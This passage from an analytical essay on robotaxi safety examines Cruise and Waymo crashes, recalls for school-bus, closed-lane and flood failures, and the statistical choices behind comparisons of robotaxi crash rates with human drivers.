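According to Exponent, the intermittent labels made no difference at this stage because the software responded to anything other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. In Tempe, changing labels had made the forecast wrong. This manoeuvre depended on the woman's location, so the software would have responded the same way if it had labelled her correctly but misjudged where she was.

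The robotaxi dragged her for about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. The software stopped the car only because her body was resisting a wheel, which it registered as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise the pullover could have continued for up to 30 metres. Exponent says an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have got out to look before driving on.

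Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already moving. Koopman argues that after a probable collision with a pedestrian, the software should at least have needed their permission to move. A robotaxi that waits for permission may block a lane or an ambulance, but these delays would occur only after such collisions, and Cruise had reported no earlier injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles.

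Exponent found no hardware or software component that had stopped working as designed. The designers had programmed the car to leave the traffic lane after a minor collision, which is usually sensible, but had not made sure that it could detect a person underneath it.

Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning. When staff met regulators that day, they didn't mention it but relied on a video to show it, which poor internet connections probably obscured in three of the meetings. They showed journalists a version that ended before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead the regulators, but it had not interviewed them.

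### Santa Monica, January 2026

The school street scene described at the start closely resembles a collision in Santa Monica, California. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and turned into 24th Street. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of the last car and ran across the road through the gap between it and the large SUV in front. The robotaxi, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

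An early news report, *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, says she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby. The NTSB's account uses video from the school and the robotaxi, so it is probably more reliable about the queue. Either way, a tall vehicle hid her until she was almost in the robotaxi's path.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the software detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her. It adds that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, but it doesn't name the model or state its assumptions. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6, so the difference could greatly affect how badly a child is hurt.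 The impact speed is Waymo's own figure; the NTSB's preliminary account gives only the speed before braking.

Some of the assumptions can be inferred from the speeds. If both cars brake at 7 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The modelled driver therefore starts to brake 2.3 metres, or 0.3 seconds at 17 mph, later than the robotaxi.

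That is a small advantage for a computer. In the Cruise case, Exponent allowed drivers 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they were expecting. If Waymo's software responded to the girl in less than about 0.6 seconds, a driver who needed 1.1 seconds would have hit her at the full 17 mph. So Waymo's model probably doesn't underestimate how quickly people react, and may even overestimate it.

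### Whether a careful driver would have been slower

The comparison assumes the human driver approaches at the same 17 mph as the robotaxi. This isolates the effect of reacting faster but leaves out the choice of how fast to drive past a queue of cars outside a school.

The effect of that decision can be calculated from Waymo's figures. For a car that slows steadily from speed v₀ to speed v₁ over a distance d, with deceleration a,

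v₁² = v₀² − 2ad

The robotaxi slowed from 17 to 6 mph, so 2ad was 17² − 6² = 253, in miles per hour squared. With the same deceleration and braking distance, it would have stopped before reaching the girl if v₀² had been no more than 253. The maximum initial speed for that is about 15.9 mph, just over 1 mph slower than the robotaxi was travelling.

For the modelled driver, who slowed from 17 to 14 mph, 2ad was only 93. The table applies both figures to lower approach speeds.

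| Speed before braking | Impact speed with the robotaxi's braking | Impact speed with the modelled driver's later braking |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | Under 2 mph | 12.8 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11.5 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 7.1 mph |

The calculation assumes constant braking from the first instant, but real brakes take a moment to reach full force. It also assumes that the girl would have been at the same point in the road, but a slower car would have arrived later. By then she might have been clear of it, or she might have run into its side.

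Assuming a fixed braking distance understates the benefit of driving slowly, because a slower car also travels less far before it starts braking. If the modelled driver takes one second to respond and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, approaching at 14.5 mph instead of 17 reduces the impact speed from 14 mph to about 6. A human who had slowed by 2.5 mph on seeing the queue would have done as well as the robotaxi, despite reacting more slowly.

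There were good reasons to slow down. It was drop-off time, doors could open at any moment along the queue of cars, and the robotaxi had just let a passenger out at the school. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, drivers should allow for hidden children, who are much more likely to be present in a queue of school traffic.

The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph before it braked, and the limit was 25. The girl was about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. The robotaxi could have left that zone at 15 mph and reached 17 by accelerating gently, so it may not have broken the lower limit. But if it had stayed at 15 mph for another two seconds, it would probably have stopped in time.

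A driver can be better than average and still be less careful than the situation requires. Waymo may well be right that its robotaxi did better than most people would have, and many parents would no doubt have driven past the queue at 20 mph or more, but the law often holds drivers to the standard of a careful and competent driver. The regulator NHTSA opened an investigation within days. The agency is asking whether the robotaxi "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, according to *Waymo robotaxi hits child school santa monica nhtsa* (2026) on techyes, a site that reposts news.

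If the software made a mistake, it did so before the girl appeared, by giving too little weight to the chance that the queue hid someone. Waymo hasn't explained how the software chose 17 mph. The software may have accounted for possible hidden children and rated the risk as acceptable, or it may have responded only to what its sensors had detected. The NTSB's March 2026 account is preliminary, and by early September the agency had not published a probable cause.

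### From a mechanism to a rate

A documented crash can reveal a flaw in many cars, because a whole fleet runs the same software. If a human driver fails to notice someone under the car, we learn little about other drivers. But Cruise recalled 950 vehicles after one collision. Cruise said in the recall notice, as quoted by NHTSA, that any of them might try to pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

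The same crash is weak evidence of how often such injuries happen. It was the first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's cars. If such injuries occur independently and at a constant rate, one in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of one per 200 million miles to one per 0.9 million. The upper end is about 220 times the lower, which is far too wide a range to compare Cruise with human drivers.

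Investigators choose crashes for their severity, so the ones they study are also unrepresentative. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these another vehicle hit the Uber, so the death in Tempe was not typical of what went wrong. No one investigates the cases in which the software mislabels a jaywalker but no crash follows.

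This limit applies to good performance too. In Santa Monica, the robotaxi braked early enough to spare a child a worse injury, but we can't judge from one quick response how reliably Waymo's cars respond to children who run into the road. To measure that, someone would have to count collisions, near misses, miles driven and the number of times a child ran out, across the fleet.

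## Repeated failures at school buses, work zones and floods

A company can tell whether it has fixed a flaw only by watching how its cars behave afterwards. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, both before and after Waymo updated its software to prevent this. Waymo has reported no injuries from either problem. Because the failures recurred, it is possible to see from the records what each repair missed, which is rarely possible after a single crash.

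Most of these records are recall filings. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report the defect to NHTSA and say how it will fix the problem. Waymo owns its robotaxis and updates their software remotely, so a recall may not take any cars off the road. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 vehicles 23 days before it filed its school bus recall.

### School buses

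Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from its side. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the robotaxi stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side. On the way, it passed close to students getting off.

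Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The rule caused no known problems at school buses until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could determine that a robotaxi waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the robotaxi would drive on to get out of the way.

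These cars had detected the bus and begun to yield to it, so a better camera would not have helped. The rule itself was reasonable. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* describes how San Francisco officials grew angry because robotaxis kept blocking emergency vehicles. The rule became dangerous when engineers changed a different part of the software, which supports Koopman's warning that an update can make earlier experience a poor guide.

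Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. Between November 5 and 17, the company installed an update that stops the cars from giving the rule about priority vehicles precedence over staying stopped for a school bus. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer said the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. According to the recall report, Waymo reviewed how often people illegally pass school buses, but the report gives no figure for people or for Waymo's cars.

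The August release probably doesn't explain all the incidents. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases since May, and any that happened before August must have had another cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but the school district in Austin, Texas, alone had counted 19 violations by then. Some of that gap may be because not every violation leads to a citation.

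Austin's school district recorded another violation on December 1, two weeks after Waymo had finished the update. By late January it had recorded 23, according to Education Week (2026). The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were getting on and off buses, about eight hours a day. Waymo refused, a district spokesman said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo would have lost many rides, but the limit would have prevented violations during those hours, whatever their cause.

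### A wrong answer from remote assistance

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin met a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

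The November update could not have prevented this, because it addressed cars wrongly deciding to move. This car had stopped correctly and moved because the assistant gave it a wrong answer. The question also combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" left unclear which the assistant was denying. The NTSB has not yet said what the assistant could see or why the answer was wrong.

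An assistant's "No" may not justify driving on, even if assistants are nearly always right. Suppose a car asks 1,000 times whether a school bus's signals are on, each time after correctly estimating a 90% chance that they are. The signals are then on in about 900 cases and off in 100. If assistants answer correctly 98% of the time, they wrongly say "No" in 18 of the 900 cases and rightly say "No" in 98 of the 100. The signals are therefore on in 18 of the 116 cases where the answer is "No", or about 16%. An empty car loses only a little time by waiting for the bus to leave, so it should require stronger evidence than one answer before it moves.

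Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them right behind the robotaxi. Staying stopped for a school bus isn't an especially high standard for a machine, but many people evidently don't meet it either.

NHTSA had already seen that remote assistance might matter. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent 40 days before the incident, asked Waymo what criteria its software and remote assistants used to decide that a car could pass a stopped bus. It also asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which is needed to calculate how often the cars fail.

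### Whether the school bus repair worked

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, by which time Waymo had finished the update.

That implies more incidents than the two districts had announced. Austin and Atlanta had together counted 25 violations before December. If NHTSA's total includes those 25, and most of them came before the update was complete, at least about as many must have come after it. Austin had counted only four more by late January, so the others happened later or elsewhere. NHTSA has not published their dates, places or causes.

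Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements could be true if the later incidents clustered between November and March.

The absence of citations from April to early November is good evidence that something changed. Austin counted four violations in the roughly six school weeks from December 1 to January 23. At that rate, it would have counted about 13 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November, so getting none by luck would be extremely unlikely. The cars may have become better at staying stopped, but Waymo may also have routed them away from buses, or the police may have issued fewer citations. A citation also requires someone to notice the violation. Waymo found the first incident it blames on the August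 release through its own monitoring, and no citation followed.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron reports that at a press event before the launch, one of Waymo's engineering directors mentioned that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. A year later, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways over incidents involving construction and police activity, so Waymo had known before the launch what kinds of scenes to prepare for.

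*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) first describes failures in Phoenix, where one robotaxi on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo stopped its freeway service.

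According to the filing, the cars entered construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the zone. The first fault, such as swerving between cones to avoid a truck, requires a change in the car's priorities, while the second requires better recognition of what the cones mean. Waymo doesn't say which fault affected which of the seven cars, or what the other hazards were. It gave the same explanation, word for word, in the version NHTSA received on June 17 and in the July 2 version, which it submitted after installing the repair.

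That repair addressed both faults. It made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave the zones higher priority, and made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also took more care to keep cars away from planned works and let remote assistance do more when a car entered a zone. The company began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return of the service on July 29.

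Between October 1 and November 6, eight more robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes. On November 5, three drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that someone could clear debris. A Waymo robotaxi passed the waiting cars and tried to get around the patrol. Officers had to block it with their vehicles, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

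Waymo narrowed its operating conditions on November 6 so that its cars would encounter fewer closures. Three days later, three of its robotaxis drove through another coned-off section, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day but kept testing with human specialists behind the wheel. Rules the DMV adopted in April allowed it to limit the ban to freeways. In 2023, it had suspended Cruise's driverless permit altogether.

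On November 19, Waymo filed a new recall of about 4,500 vehicles over closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the final remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and the cars stay off freeways in the meantime.

These failures tend to come in clusters. The 13 entries that the June recall lists by date happened on three days, as one would expect of cars that run identical software. The company could warn the other cars when the first one enters a closed lane. The filing doesn't show how many minutes separated the seven entries on May 18, so outsiders can't judge whether a warning would have come in time.

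Clustering also makes it hard to judge the effect of the November 6 restriction. Three cars entering one closure is closer to one failure than to three. At the autumn's earlier rate of eight cars in 37 days, an incident on one of the next three nights would not have been surprising. The November 9 incident therefore proves that the restriction had gaps, but not that it had no effect.

### Floods, hidden officers, smoke and power cuts

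On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the robotaxi detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down before driving in.

That day Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to its maps. These restrictions work only if the company can predict where the water will be. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still developing the final remedy. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

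Waymo's second recall of November 19 followed a crash on May 8. A robotaxi had correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic at a junction, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. After they passed, the robotaxi drove on without a signal to go and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain a command while the person who had given it was out of sight, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Uber's software in Tempe similarly discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. A van could hide a school crossing guard in the same way. Waymo finished installing the repair on November 6, six months after the crash.

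Zoox recalled more than a hundred robotaxis in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke. One had driven into an active emergency scene, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. This was a failure of perception, but making the cars more sensitive to smoke could also make them brake for steam.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis shut down in the street. A city-wide failure can overload remote assistance even if every assistant gives the right answers. If 500 cars requested help at once, with 50 assistants on duty and each question taking 30 seconds, the last car would wait five minutes for an answer, and it might have to ask again at the next dark traffic light. Engadget also mentions a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, that left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road.

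Tesla has no comparable record of recurring robotaxi failures followed by repairs. NHTSA has investigated how Tesla's driving software performs in poor visibility, which is mainly a perception problem. The agency also began investigating Tesla's new robotaxi, the Cybercab, a day after it launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

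### Repairing a case and closing a class

The table groups the Waymo incidents that have detailed official accounts by type of fault and lists the main facts missing from those accounts.

| Incident | Where the fault lay | What the account leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Meaning, then choice of action | How many stopped buses the cars met |
| School bus, January 12, 2026 | Human help | What the assistant could see |
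| Ramp closures, April 2026 | Perception or meaning | Whether the cars missed the signs or misread them |
| Coned-off lanes, May 2026 | Meaning, choice of action or both | Which fault affected which cars |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Choice of action | Why the software treated slowing down as enough |

Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said after the freeway ban that an automated vehicle often "can't understand context", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). That fits a car that judges it is blocking a school bus, but not the flood case, in which the car detected the danger and drove on anyway. Engineers might therefore improve the car's understanding of scenes without fixing that fault.

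A repair usually removes only one cause of a failure. A car must always stay stopped at a school bus until the signals stop, but it can fail to do so because it judges that it is in the way, because it can't tell whether the lights are flashing, or because an assistant misinforms it. Waymo's November update dealt mainly with the first cause. Its engineers could keep adding causes to the list, but, as described earlier, rare events may be too varied for anyone to list them all.

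The June recall shows how narrow a repair can be. Among other things, the update improved how a car responds to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". The patrol cars on Interstate 280 were holding traffic back because of debris, so this improvement may not have applied. Advance information about planned works wouldn't have helped either, because the closure was unplanned. To a human driver, a ramp sign, a row of cones and a line of patrol cars all mean that someone has closed the road. Software that had learned this general meaning could handle kinds of closure it had never been shown.

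To show that it has fixed a class of failures, a company would first have to define the class by what the car must do, such as stay out of any lane that someone has closed. If it defines the class by a fault in its code, it can truthfully report that it has fixed the fault even if its cars still enter closed lanes for other reasons.

It would then have to count encounters as well as failures. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a week for 30 weeks and passes none of them illegally. If the encounters are independent, this shows with 95% confidence that the cars fail less than once in 10,000 buses. With one violation, the fleet would need about 47,000 encounters to show the same thing, instead of about 30,000. For work zones, the company should count each closure once, however many cars pass it, because twenty robotaxis that correctly pass the same row of cones provide little more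 evidence than one.

The count also has to include failures that nobody reports. Comparing two independent sets of records can show roughly how many are missing. Suppose cameras on buses record 20 violations, Waymo's logs record 15, and 12 appear in both. The cameras recorded 12 of the 15 in the logs, or 80%. If they recorded 80% of all violations, there were 25 in total. The two sets together contain 23, so about two went unrecorded. The true number is probably higher, because flagrant violations are more likely to appear in both sets.

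Road records accumulate slowly and contain few unusual scenes, so the company would also need staged tests. Independent testers could set up closures that the engineers hadn't seen, such as one with a flare instead of cones or a worker waving a jacket. The tests should include the remote assistants, who are part of the system that failed in Austin. The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the freeway ban, but it hasn't said publicly how many failures it would tolerate or who would run the tests.

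Any such evidence applies only to the version of the software that produced it, so the company would have to repeat the staged tests before every release, even if its engineers believed the changes had nothing to do with buses or cones.

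## Injury and crash rates of robotaxi fleets

Injury rates are easier to calculate than rates of failure at school buses and closed lanes, because Waymo publishes the distance its cars have driven without a human driver, which it calls rider-only miles. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving their self-driving cars. Researchers can divide the crashes by the miles and compare the result with a human benchmark, the crash or injury rate of human drivers.

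### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crash counts with the counts Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The confidence intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts, with the human rate taken as exact.

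| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
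| Injury crash involving a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

These intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count, but not for errors in the human benchmark or missing crashes. Serious crashes are so few that one or two missing cases would visibly change Waymo's rate. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the crash as unknown until it gets the report. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. A motorcyclist also died in a collision with a Waymo in Arizona in 2025. Yet Waymo's figures imply only one serious crash in the Phoenix area. The police may have rated the SUV driver's injuries as less than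 serious, or their report may not have arrived in time. Even so, one more serious crash would lower the reduction only from 95% to 93%.

Waymo's researchers have published earlier comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal. The first, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), covered 7.1 million miles. An abstract on Waymo's site gives 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 2.80 for human drivers, a difference of 85%, although later papers cite 80%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the robotaxis had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo's current figures use the same methods, but peer reviewers have not checked them.

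The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so having newer vehicles explains little of Waymo's advantage.

### Building a human benchmark

In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles driven, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in such a crash, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Robotaxi companies count each of their own vehicles that crashes, so their rates should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 instead understates the crash rate of human drivers by more than 40%.

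The benchmark should also cover similar roads. Waymo takes police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Crowded districts usually have higher crash rates, so this weighting tends to raise the human crash rate, which seems fair because the robotaxis face the same traffic. Waymo cannot match the time of day, because the human mileage data come only as annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison would be unfair to a fleet that did a larger share of its driving then than people do.

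Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco therefore accounts for 54% of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers, but only 30% of the miles.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo assumes 100 human injury crashes for every 68 in the police records. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that drivers in its cities may report more or fewer. Waymo does not adjust for unreported crashes when it counts human crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags. This probably favours human drivers, because some of their crashes are missing from the records, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own.

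Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. The rule applies equally to both, but it could hide a danger that is more common with robotaxis. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that, in October 2025, took a wrong turn onto a freeway it wasn't cleared for and stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got past safely, but a Honda SUV trying to go around it hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain. If neither vehicle touched the Waymo, as the account suggests, this crash would be missing from the comparison even if it had happened on an ordinary street.

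Waymo has also dropped two comparisons that covered minor crashes. Waymo (2025) explains that it stopped displaying results for police-reported crashes because California police records omit many crashes that damage only property. It stopped comparing crashes with any damage at all after NHTSA changed its reporting rules in June 2025. Companies now have to report a crash that causes no injury and less than $1,000 of damage only if their car hit something or no other vehicle was involved, and no records of human drivers' crashes follow that rule. Both reasons are sound, but the remaining comparisons are more favorable to Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that in the study of 7.1 million miles, the reduction was 55% for police-reported crashes and 80% for injury crashes.

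The change in reporting rules also distorts trends. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall must come from leaving out minor crashes that companies no longer have to report.

Robotaxis often drive with nobody aboard, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Jang compared 167 of the more severe crashes of driverless cars with human drivers' crashes of similar severity. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes, 28% of the driverless crashes, and 44% of the driverless crashes with someone aboard. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between human and driverless crashes. If all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as those with someone aboard, its injury count would be about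 56% higher. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty cars explain only part of its advantage.

Waymo counts every crash, regardless of who caused it. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or inflated an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was stopped at a light or stop sign. When a Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always being too cautious, such as by stopping in a bad place. Counting crashes that other drivers caused makes the robotaxis look worse, but leaving them out would require someone to judge fault in every crash, both for the robotaxis and for the human drivers they are compared with.

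The table shows roughly how much four of these choices, all made by Waymo, affect the 82% reduction in injury crashes.

| Waymo's choice | Which side it favours | Reduction with a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Adds unreported human crashes | Waymo, if drivers in its cities report more than the national average | 74% with no correction |
| Includes empty robotaxis | Waymo | 72% if all crashes injured people as often as those with someone aboard |
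| Uses a high human rate for San Francisco | Waymo, if the rate is too high | 76% if the true rate is half as high |
| Includes rear-end crashes | Human drivers | 89% without them |

Changing the first three together would still leave a reduction of about 44%. No single choice accounts for Waymo's advantage, but its size depends heavily on all of them.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for judging its effect on today's traffic. Nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate how much of Waymo's advantage would remain over careful drivers.

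### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. Engadget incorrectly reported the figure as 65%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains how the researchers calculated it.

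One study started with the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others had sent NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates, the researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because the software wasn't driving, the car wasn't on a public road, or there had been no real crash. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 to the police. They counted a crash that inflated an airbag, for example, but not one in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% met this standard, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no driver.

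Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver in that time, or 1.28 per million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the human rate as 4.06. Because there were so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 60% to 76%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own result.

IIHS therefore counted only the robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would report, whereas Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for underreporting. IIHS's approach probably favours human drivers, because people often fail to report such crashes. Robotaxis also carry expensive sensors, so a minor collision can cause enough damage to be counted.

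The human figure may also be too low because it may include freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use during the study. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways. If the human total includes freeways and they carry 35% of the miles, the human rate on other roads would be 4.06 × 0.78 / 0.65, or about 4.9 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 68%.

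Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Yet among the first three cities, Waymo claims its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. Crashes missing from Californian police records make human drivers look safer, which could explain part of this difference. But Los Angeles is in California too, so the two cities must differ in some other way, perhaps in how their police record minor crashes. Until someone identifies that difference, San Francisco's figures, which have a large weight in Waymo's total, deserve less trust than the others.

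*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS announcement, also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. If Waymo's cars regularly braked hard for no reason, one would expect them to be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars. Needless braking may still cause some of these crashes, but evidently not enough to push their rate above that of human-driven cars.

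Although the researchers did their analysis independently, they relied on mileage figures from Waymo and crash reports written by the companies. Jang shows that the companies' wording could influence how crashes are judged. He had a language model classify crashes from the companies' written accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Its answers followed the accounts' framing, even though Jang had instructed it to use only the points of contact. Trained human readers may be less influenced by the framing, but they read the same accounts.

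### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major American robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including those with a safety driver aboard, but could not calculate crash rates. The Los Angeles Times reports that Zoox had 18 crashes in California in 2026. That would be a high rate over one million miles, even for minor crashes, but a low rate over ten million.

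Raw crash counts mostly reflect fleet size. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 self-driving crashes in California by November 19, 2026, but this doesn't mean that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than Zoox's.

Engadget says Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their launch in Austin, but gives no figures. Such a comparison would need the same care as Waymo's, because counting every scrape Tesla reported but only the human crashes that reached the police would make Tesla look worse than it is. NHTSA's reporting order doesn't cover Chinese fleets, and the breakdown in Wuhan isn't enough to work out their crash rate.

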